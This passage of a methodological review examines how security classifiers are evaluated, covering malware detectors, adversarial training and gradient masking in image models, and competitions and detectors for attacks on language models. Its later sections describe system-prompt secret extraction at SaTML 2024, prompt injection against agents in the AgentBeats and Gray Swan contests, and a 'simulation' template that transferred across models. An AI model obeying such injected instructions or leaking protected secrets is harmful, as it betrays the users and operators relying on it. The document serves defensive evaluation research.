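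The classifiers' ranking changed too, whereas image classifiers had kept almost the same ranking on Recht and colleagues' new photographs. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three classifiers that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, but the lowest AUT over the 24 months, at 0.32. DREBIN had 0.58 and a deep-learning classifier had 0.64. DREBIN was ahead of the deep-learning classifier for the first few months, so it might be the better choice for a company that retrains often.

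Only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58 can be blamed on a flawed test. Malware also changes over time, and the time-ordered classifier learned from one year of apps instead of most of three. The size of the fall therefore doesn't measure how far the builders had tuned their classifier to the test. A company deciding what to install can reasonably ignore these separate causes, since its classifier will face new malware with only old training data.

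Later work kept and refined the approach. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), finds that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even after retraining. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) points out that a single cut-off date can produce good results by chance, if the months after it happen to resemble the months before. It recommends repeating the test with a window that moves through the data. It also questions the fixed 10% share of malware, because the share varies from month to month in the archive that Pendlebury and colleagues used, and finding the true figure would require help from industry.

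Decay can be much milder than it was for DREBIN. *AsmRAG* (2026), which proposes a detector based on retrieving similar code, split a time-ordered test set from June 2023 to December 2024 into four periods. The F1 of an established detector, EMBER, fell from 0.948 in the first period to 0.905 in the last, while the new detector's fell from 0.968 to 0.951. These figures show only the decline after the cut-off, so they can't be compared with the gap between shuffled and time-ordered tests. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, judges that the two biases still invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. It adds that most security benchmarks lack a usable time axis, so researchers can't use them to study decay.

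Splitting an archive by date also gives weaker evidence than freezing the classifier before the test malware appears. Someone who designs a classifier in 2026 and tests it on malware from 2024 may keep that malware out of the training data, but has had two years to read about it and can try several designs on the same split. To rule this out, testers have to freeze the classifier first and then wait for new malware, as AV-Comparatives did.

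## Image classifiers trained against one attack and tested against others

Image classifiers are convenient for studying whether training on one attack protects against another. Researchers can compute new attacks from the classifier itself in seconds, whereas an antivirus laboratory has to wait for criminals to write new malware.

These attacks produce adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but that a classifier gets wrong. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than a limit, ε. With ε = 8, for example, a brightness of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the defended classifier still classifies correctly.

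### One step and many steps

The two standard attacks both use the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its true label and L is the loss. If the loss were linear in x, no attack within the limit could raise it more than this one does. But the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point, and if the loss curves, a single long step can end at an image the classifier still labels correctly.

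The many-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to the limit. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, and the remaining steps can correct pixels that first moved in the wrong direction. Evaluators often start from several random points within the limit and keep whichever attempt works.

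In adversarial training, builders keep generating attacks on the current version of their model and train it to classify the attacked images correctly. Ideally they would solve

min over θ of Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for the change to the image. In other words, they want the model that does best against the worst permitted change to each image. For a large network, finding that worst change exactly takes too long, so they use an attack to approximate it. PGD with N steps makes training roughly N times slower, which gives builders a strong reason to train on the one-step attack instead.

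Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, did this on ImageNet. They used a version of the one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class the model considers least likely. These are the accuracies at ε = 16:

| Attack | Undefended model | Model trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
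| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, away from the true class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained model classified 77.6% of unaltered images correctly. The training had made the one-step attack almost ineffective, but it gave practically no protection against the many-step attacks.

Holding out an attack would not necessarily have revealed this. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on any one-step attack made the model more robust to all the other one-step attacks they tried. An evaluator who withheld one of those would have concluded that the defence worked on unseen attacks. Models trained with a single fixed size of change, ε, also became robust only to that size, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε at random for each training image.

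### Label leaking

In one experiment, Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a model with the standard one-step attack. It correctly classified 88.7% of images attacked at ε = 8, but only 76.6% of unaltered images.

This result arises because the formula for the attack contains the true label y, so the pattern of changes depends on the right answer. If pushing images away from "cat" leaves a recognisable pattern, a model can learn to answer "cat" whenever it finds that pattern. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. It disappeared when they used a one-step attack that ignores the true label (accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on attacked ones). It also disappeared when they used an attack with many steps, presumably because the resulting changes are harder to predict.

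Using new photographs doesn't solve the problem, because an evaluator who attacks them with the same formula adds the same kind of clue to each one's label. A small leak is also easy to miss. Kurakin and colleagues went back to an older classifier of handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than that, so the leak never raised the score enough to look suspicious. They recommend computing the attack from the model's predicted label instead of the true one.

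### Gradient masking

Avoiding label leaking doesn't solve the main problem, since the model in the table above had trained on an attack that doesn't use the true label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained what had happened to that model in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training on a one-step attack can reach a low training loss in two ways. The model may come to resist every small change to an image, or its loss may curve so sharply around each image that the gradient there no longer points towards a harmful change. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

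Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of it. The model classified 73.4% of images correctly when they computed the one-step attack on the model itself, but only 63.7% when they computed it on a different, undefended model and used the altered images on the trained one. An attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without access, since the first could always use the second's attack. The attacks computed on the trained model were also unusually weak against other models, which suggests that the training had weakened the attacks themselves and not just made the model better at withstanding them.

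They then changed the attack to move the image a short distance in a random direction, away from the sharply curved region, before computing the gradient. The attack still needed only one gradient and stayed within the same limit, but the trained model's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 35.2%. An undefended model's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 20.0%, so the benefit of the training shrank from 43 percentage points to 15. The random step lowered the trained model's accuracy more than a second gradient step did.

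Training a model on the improved attack may still leave it vulnerable to other attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way, it got more than 90% of images right against the new attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

Their own remedy was to compute some of the training attacks on other models, whose gradients the training can't distort. They tested it with attacks computed on models that had not been used in training. Against the worst of these attacks, accuracy rose from 59.2% for the earlier model to 66.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 2 points. The new models remained about as vulnerable as before to an attacker with full access who takes many steps. The held-out models were therefore a fair test against outsiders who reuse attacks computed on other models, but a good result on that test is little evidence of how the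 defence would perform against attackers with full access.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training can work after all, but that it sometimes fails completely. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and tested them with a strong version of PGD that used 50 steps and 10 random restarts:

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
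|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of size 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of size 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Accuracy on unaltered images does not show which models have failed. Within a couple of passes through the training data, a reasonably robust model loses all its resistance to PGD while still doing well against the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues call this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting.

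The model has overfitted to the attack and not to the photographs, so its accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Testing new photographs with the same one-step attack would probably miss the failure, but Wong and colleagues found that a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images was enough to detect it. When they stopped training the first model in the table before it collapsed, its accuracy under PGD was 38.86% instead of zero, although its accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 71.14%.

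One explanation is that the failed models were trained on too narrow a range of changes. A single step from the original image moves each pixel by the full ε or not at all, so the model never trains on anything in between, and the attacks that beat it tend to use those intermediate values. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this explanation. It argues that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance.

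The disagreement matters in practice because the random start doesn't fully solve the problem. At ε = 16, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% accuracy under PGD for one-step training with a random start, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that on CIFAR-10 the random start only delays the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. Wong and colleagues trained the one-step models in the table for 30 passes, so they may have stopped before the collapse.

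On very small networks, researchers can measure robustness without choosing an attack. Wong and colleagues tested two small digit classifiers with an exact verification method, which calculates whether any permitted change would cause an error. With changes limited to a tenth of the brightness range, it confirmed 96.8% accuracy for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training, and no attack within that limit can lower those figures. The calculation was too slow for their larger networks, so their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results still depend on how good the test attack was.

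### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

By 2018, testing against many-step attacks had become standard, and new defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine had been presented as robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and one partly.

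They used a different technique for each cause:

- Some defences process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real operation but, when computing the gradient, substitutes a smooth approximation or simply assumes that the image came through unchanged.
- Other defences add randomness, so a gradient from one run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
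- A defence that repeats a calculation many times can produce gradients that shrink to nothing or become enormous. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of different variables to avoid the repetition.

One of the defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its builders had tested it with an attack computed over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left it with 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack over a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the whole range of patterns and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. The original attack had overfitted to its small set of patterns, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

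Another defence changed how the network represents pixel values and added adversarial training, using an attack its builders had devised for the purpose. They reported 80% accuracy at ε = 8. Because the model had trained against a weak attack, its accuracy fell to 30% under the new, stronger attack, lower than adversarial training achieved without the changed representation.

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not discredit both used adversarial training. One, trained on PGD, kept 47% accuracy at ε = 8. The other kept only 15% at half that ε, but its builders had tested it with a strong attack and claimed no higher accuracy.

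Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
2. An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. Raising the limit doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

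Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed five signs that a defence masks its gradients. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences mask their gradients without showing these signs. Any one of the signs is a good reason to distrust a defence's robustness score, but the absence of all five is much weaker evidence that the score is accurate.

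Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data. If the builders change the defence after seeing the result, they need a new attack designed for the changed defence. Many researchers followed the advice to test adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences their builders tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

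In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Almost all the defences had already undergone some kind of adaptive testing. The researchers chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of the failure rate among all published defences. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't keep only the ones they could break.

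The builders' adaptive tests often reused attacks that had broken some earlier defence. One defence added noise to an image and flagged it as an attack if the classifier's scores changed too much. Its builders tested it with PGD averaged over the noise, which Athalye and colleagues had used successfully, and reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. But ordinary PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in its wrong answer, which made the attacks detectable. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack to reproduce the scores of a genuine image from another class, and the detector then caught none of the attacks.

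Another defence combined several networks and had a reported accuracy of 57% at ε = 8. Its builders also tested it with a limit of half the full brightness range, where accuracy fell to nearly 40%, and they took the decline as evidence of robustness. But a limit that large lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, and no classifier could then label 40% of the images correctly if they came from ten equally common classes. The attack must have been failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically unstable calculation in the code, removed it from the attack and brought accuracy at ε = 8 below 5%.

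A third defence used a component that deliberately makes the network's output jump at tiny changes to the image. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. An attack that averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image reduced this to 0.16%, so the component removed the protection that adversarial training gives on its own.

The successful attacks required no new tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the builders had tried. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques may still have merit. They also say that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

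### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers still needed a way to compare defences without spending weeks on each one. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks that need no manual tuning. Three follow gradients. The fourth searches at random and uses only the classifier's output scores, so masked gradients alone won't stop the fourth attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right under all four. RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched the same year, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

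AutoAttack removed the easiest way to inflate a score, which was to run a weak attack with too few steps. It also computes new image changes for each model, so a builder gains nothing by memorising a list of attacked images. But its four attack methods are public, so builders can use AutoAttack as a development set and end up with a defence that resists only those four methods.

RobustBench's organisers have tried to guard against this. They generally exclude defences with features known to distort AutoAttack's results, such as randomness or gradients that are zero everywhere. They also flag entries whose AutoAttack score looks unreliable and accept results from adaptive attacks on them. If an outside attack reduces accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure. This division of labour is sensible because AutoAttack takes little enough computation to run on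 every entry, which leaves people free to concentrate on the suspicious ones. But it depends on the flags, and the warning from Popovic and colleagues about the five signs applies to them too. A defence with an inflated AutoAttack score that isn't flagged may keep that score until someone decides to attack it anyway.

New image defences were still failing well-known checks at the end of 2024. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined one and found that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of gradient masking. One is a simple plot of the loss around an image, which was full of spikes where an ordinary gradient attack gets stuck. The paper still lists gradient masking among the most common reasons that defences look effective and later break, more than six years after Athalye and colleagues described how to get round it. Defences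 for language models have since had similar problems with adaptive attacks.

### Changes of a different kind

The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations used the limits that the builders had chosen. This was the right way to check the builders' claims, but a real attacker has no reason to respect a limit on how much each pixel may change. Athalye and colleagues note that even PGD training gives only limited protection against attacks that measure the size of a change differently, such as by its total over the whole image.

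*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests classifiers on attacks they were not trained against. It includes four new attacks devised for the paper, among them artificial fog and snow that the attacker shapes to mislead the classifier. The existing defences tested had little robustness to the unforeseen attacks, and the usual test, which limits how much an attack can change each pixel, measured only a narrow part of robustness.

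An evaluator needs a common scale to compare results across such different attacks, because a limit of 8 brightness levels has no obvious equivalent in fog. A defence that keeps 30% accuracy in both fog and snow may have done badly against the fog and well against the snow, if the snow was much thicker. One solution is to train a reference model on each kind of attack and express the defence's accuracy as a share of the reference model's. If the model trained on fog keeps 60% accuracy in fog and the one trained on snow keeps 35% in snow, the defence has half the robustness that direct training achieves against fog and about 86% of it against snow.

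The attacks in ImageNet-UA are unforeseen only to builders who haven't trained on them. Because the attacks are now public and any builder can train on them, an evaluator needs new ones, just as an antivirus laboratory needs new malware for each round of testing.

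## Contests between unseen attacks and unseen defences

An evaluator who needs new attacks can hold a contest to get other people to write them. Some teams build attacks and others build defences, all using development material from the organisers. After a deadline, the organisers score the defences by running the attacks against them, usually on data that neither side has seen. Neither side has seen the other's entries before then. A contest also gives someone a reason to attack each defence hard, which its own builders rarely have.

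### The NIPS 2017 contest on images

The research group Google Brain held a contest on adversarial images for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that researchers could not easily tell whether a new defence worked or had not yet been tested against an attack that could defeat it.

The contest had three tracks. In one, teams submitted attacks that had to make a classifier give any wrong answer. In another, the attacks had to make it give a particular wrong answer. In the third, teams submitted classifiers meant to withstand such attacks. The organisers ran all the programs, and attackers could not query the defences.

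The organisers collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. Teams could test their entries on the development images in three optional rounds in August and September. In every round, the organisers limited pixel changes to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels, chosen at random for each batch of 100 images.

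A defence's score was its accuracy averaged over all the attacks. After the contest, the organisers also computed its accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most:

score(d) = average over attacks a of accuracy(d, a)

worst-case score(d) = minimum over attacks a of accuracy(d, a)

The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks. These are the results for four of the defences:

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
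|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The defence with the best worst-case accuracy came 24th, because the ranking used average accuracy. A defence that stopped 150 weak attacks completely but failed completely against six strong ones would have scored 96%. Similarly, the winning attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, but only 13.6% against the defence that resisted it best.

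TSAIL's defence removed the attacker's changes from an image before classifying it. The team trained it on 14 kinds of attack, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Its score of 95.3% on new images and other teams' attacks is good evidence that it had learned to handle more than those 14.

The defences were more familiar to the attackers than the design suggests, though. The first-, second- and fourth-placed defences all used public classifiers hardened with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble training, and TSAIL had developed the winning attack on several of the same classifiers. Attackers still didn't know how each team would process the image before classifying it.

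That secrecy probably helped. The iyswim team resized and padded each image at random, and notes that the attackers didn't know about this step. The team reported that attackers who did know still couldn't break the defence completely, but Athalye and colleagues later defeated random resizing and padding. The 92.4% is therefore a fair estimate of how well the defence works against outsiders who can neither inspect nor query it, but weak evidence of how well it works against anyone else.

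Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, built an attack on seven classifiers and held others out to check whether it transferred. At the limit of 16 levels, the attack fooled the two adversarially trained classifiers it was built on 87% and 84% of the time, but fooled two held-out ones only 63% and 58% of the time. An attack can evidently overfit to the defences it was built on, even when the new ones were trained similarly.

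### Capture the flag at SaTML 2024

In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, attackers could study the defences only after the defenders had finished (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 2024). The organisers hid a six-character secret in the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. Defenders could add their own instructions and two filters on the chatbot's output, one written in Python and one run by a language model. They built their defences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

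The organisers also measured each defence's benign utility on ordinary benchmark questions. Teams could check their defences on one sample of questions, but the organisers used a somewhat different sample to decide which defences to accept. They also inspected the defences and reserved the right to disqualify any that overfitted to the questions. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

The attack phase had two overlapping parts:

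1. In the practice part, attackers could chat with any defence as often as they liked. The defence was the final version, but the secrets were random.
2. In the scored part, each defence had one fixed secret, and each team had ten guesses at it. A correct guess earned 1,000 points if the team had used one chat, and 50 fewer for each additional chat. A defence also lost 15% of its value each time another team broke it, so the hardest defences were worth the most.

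Attackers extracted a secret from each of the 44 defences at least once, and the prize for the best defence went to the one that the fewest teams had broken. Teams extracted a secret in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of a team with a defence it attacked (51%), although only 4% of the 137,063 chats succeeded. Because teams make many attempts, the 51% is the better guide to what happens when an attacker persists. It may overstate the danger to a company that watches for attacks and updates its filters, since the contest's defences had to stay unchanged.

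Participants often guessed correctly that other teams would build defences like their own. All three winning defences included decoy secrets, and the winning attackers worked out how to get past decoys. Two of the three winning attack teams had also built one of the winning defences. Organisers can't hold out ideas that many teams will have independently, even if they keep each team's defence secret until the deadline.

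### The AgentBeats Security Arena

In March and April 2026, the cloud-computing company Lambda ran a contest between automated attacking and defending agents on AgentBeats, a platform from the University of California, Berkeley. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is the organisers' account. Teams submitted harnesses, the programs that write a model's prompts, keep its records and read its answers. Every harness ran on the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, so the contest compared harnesses, not models. Teams submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organisers added a baseline for each role.

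Teams developed their harnesses on ten scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 others. In one, the defender rates the security of suppliers, and the attacker controls one supplier's answer to a questionnaire. The attack succeeds if that supplier gets at least 70 points. The attacker had up to ten rounds and could learn from the defender's earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

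Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 battles, or 19.6%. The attack success rate ranged from 8.5% to 32.2% across defenders, excluding two whose software often failed, and was 29.6% for the baseline. The harness alone can therefore make a large difference. The more secure defenders didn't seem to be refusing ordinary work. The median team completed 96.6% of harmless tasks at the first attempt, and security had almost no correlation with success on those tasks. However, the harmless tasks came from the development scenarios and may have involved different versions of the harnesses.

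The held-out scenarios exposed some tuning by attackers. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, two teams moved by at least 13 places between the public ranking and the final one. The team that fell had built an attacker that identified the type of scenario and chose a specialised method for it, while the team that rose had used general methods without sorting scenarios. These are only two teams, picked out because they moved so far, but their designs plausibly explain the change.

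The attack success rate also depended on the scoring rule. The contest's original records counted 838 battles in which the defender's software failed as wins for the attacker, which raised the overall rate from 19.6% to 23.2%. A stricter check of the defenders' answers lowers the rate to 14.4%. Jain warns in *Securing Agents in the Wild* that simple methods such as keyword matching often misclassify safe refusals as successful attacks.

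### When one attack works on many defences

Some public competitions invite people to attack finished models instead of defences submitted by other contestants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such competition, the Gray Swan competition with 464 participants mentioned earlier. Participants attacked 13 models, which appeared under random names, in 41 scenarios. The models' developers had not seen the attacks, but several had helped design the scenarios. The models were not held out from the attackers, who could try a model repeatedly and read its replies.

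The researchers later measured transfer by running 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, on all 13 models and two more. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, though there were only 44 of these attacks. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Jain and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they replayed successful attacks from a separate experiment. Those that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

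The replayed attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time on the original target and 11.8% on other models. A low transfer rate is weak evidence that the new target is secure, because a live attacker would drop the old attack and look for another. In a small test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their previous attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of tries but no such record won none.

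A high transfer rate is a reason to check what the defences have in common. Every AgentBeats defender used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and the baseline and the other defenders did badly in nearly the same scenarios (rank correlation 0.95). An attack that beats twenty such defenders may exploit a single flaw in the model that none of the harnesses fixed. Many of the leading defences in the 2017 contest also shared classifiers.

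Transfer between different companies' models is better evidence of a general weakness. In the Gray Swan competition, one participant wrote a template that presents the situation to the model as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the cause is something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. But these figures count only successes, so they don't show how often the template failed. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which makes attacks look more transferable than they are.

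The transfer rate also varies. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks from an earlier Gray Swan competition transferred to other models. That competition, the subject of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), drew 1.8 million attempts.

### What a contest score means

A contest score depends on who entered. If ten more teams had submitted weak attacks in 2017, most defences would have had higher average scores without being any more secure. A weak attack can't raise a worst-case score, but that score still depends on whether anyone skilled entered. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on their results.

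Prizes affect how hard people try and what they try to do. The 2026 Gray Swan competition had a prize pool of $40,000, and Lambda offered $5,000 for first place in its arena. Criminals might put much more effort into attacking an agent with access to a company's bank account. According to Gray Swan's *agent red teaming*, the 2025 competition paid $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed. This brings in more people but probably also more clumsy attempts. The human red-teaming competition that Nasr and colleagues ran against language-model defences paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so contestants had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked.

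Scores also go out of date as attackers learn from one another. The 2025 rules barred participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the event. In 2026, Gray Swan withheld most of the attack texts from the public but gave participating developers the attacks on their own models. A developer can use those attacks to improve its next model, but the attacks then become part of its development set. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan quarterly competitions with new scenarios and the latest models.

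Saved attacks can also make a newer model look better than it is, even if its developer never trained on them. In the transfer test, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because some of the attacks were saved for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition. The newer model may well be more robust, but a fair comparison would leave out the attacks found on the older one or let people attack both models afresh.

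## Detectors of malicious prompts tested on data from elsewhere

Attacks saved from competitions and games often become public datasets. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains email-based prompt injections from a Microsoft challenge, and Mosscap contains attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. Researchers and companies use such datasets to train detectors, which classify a prompt as malicious or benign before a model acts on it.

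Each dataset of malicious prompts covers only a few kinds of attack, so developers usually pool many datasets. They add harmless text from other sources, such as old company emails or questions that people wrote to train chatbots. Then they shuffle the pool, train the detector on most of it and test it on the rest. Detectors often score an AUC above 0.99 on such tests, but the test prompts, though new to the detector, come from the same sources as the training prompts.

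### What a random split lets a detector learn

The malicious and harmless prompts in a pool mostly come from different datasets, and each dataset has distinctive features. In Fomin's pool, six datasets are wholly malicious and five are wholly benign, and these eleven supply 61% of the samples. All 10,114 Mosscap samples come with the same instruction to keep a password secret, so a detector that recognises this instruction can label them all malicious without considering what the user asked. It can also learn to treat anything resembling an email from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, as harmless, because the Enron dataset contains no attacks.

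Researchers call rules like these shortcuts. They work as well on the test prompts as on the training prompts, because a random split puts prompts from every dataset in both sets. But they fail in real use, where an attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email and most people who talk to a chatbot that has a password aren't trying to steal it.

A random split also scatters near-duplicates across the training and test sets. In the earlier example, the 500 attacks consist of 25 templates in 20 wordings each. If the builders put a random fifth of the attacks in the test set, about 16 wordings of each template stay in the training data, so the test mostly measures whether the detector recognises templates it has seen. Builders can prevent this by grouping near-duplicates before the split and keeping each group in one set. Grouping doesn't remove shortcuts, though, since two quite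 different emails from one dataset may still share its formatting.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and may benefit from evidence that existing detectors do poorly. Fomin presented the study at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does. But the datasets are public and Fomin released the code, so other researchers can check the results.

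The pool has 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. Fomin's main detector is a linear probe. It runs each prompt through an open language model, records the model's internal values at the end of the user's message, and combines them in a weighted sum that gives the probability of an attack. Fomin withheld each dataset in turn, trained the detector on the others, and pooled the scores from the withheld datasets.

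Fomin calls this leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. It took 17 rounds, because Fomin merged Gandalf, a small password dataset, into the much larger Mosscap, which uses the same instruction. These are the results for detectors built on four language models, with ordinary five-fold cross-validation for comparison:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on withheld datasets |
|---|---|---|
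| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the detector ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in about 1 pair in 250 in cross-validation and about 1 in 11 on withheld datasets. The four detectors look equally good in cross-validation, but the two Qwen ones lost about twice as much as the others. (Fomin gives the last gap as 16.5 points, though the two AUCs differ by 16.9.)

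Part of the drop may come from pooling, because the pooled AUC compares prompts scored by 17 different detectors, one from each round, whose scores aren't on quite the same scale. On the other hand, Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its accuracy on the withheld datasets. Those datasets therefore served as a development set for that choice, and the AUCs in the right-hand column may be slightly too high.

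Six of the datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could also compare the Llama detector's accuracy on a dataset before and after withholding it:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset used in training | Accuracy, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
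| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The largest drop was on the jayavibhav dataset, where half the prompts are malicious and half are benign, so single-label datasets can't fully explain the drops. The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, which makes the small gaps at the bottom of the table hard to interpret.

Results on one language model were also a poor guide to results on another. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks that hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. When Fomin withheld it from training, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks and the smallest Qwen detector caught none.

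Even after the drop, the Llama detector compared fairly well with existing products. At a similar false positive rate (3.7% against 3.0%), it caught 53% of indirect prompt injections, while Meta's LlamaGuard caught 27%. LlamaGuard did much better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% against the Llama detector's 65%. Fomin found that two existing guard models and a language model used as a judge caught between 7% and 37% of indirect injections. A high detection rate alone is a bad reason to choose a product. One detector on the market caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

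### Dataset shortcuts and attempts to remove them

Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the internal values that the detector reads, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. The detector could therefore rely on differences between the datasets as a shortcut, although this result doesn't show that it does.

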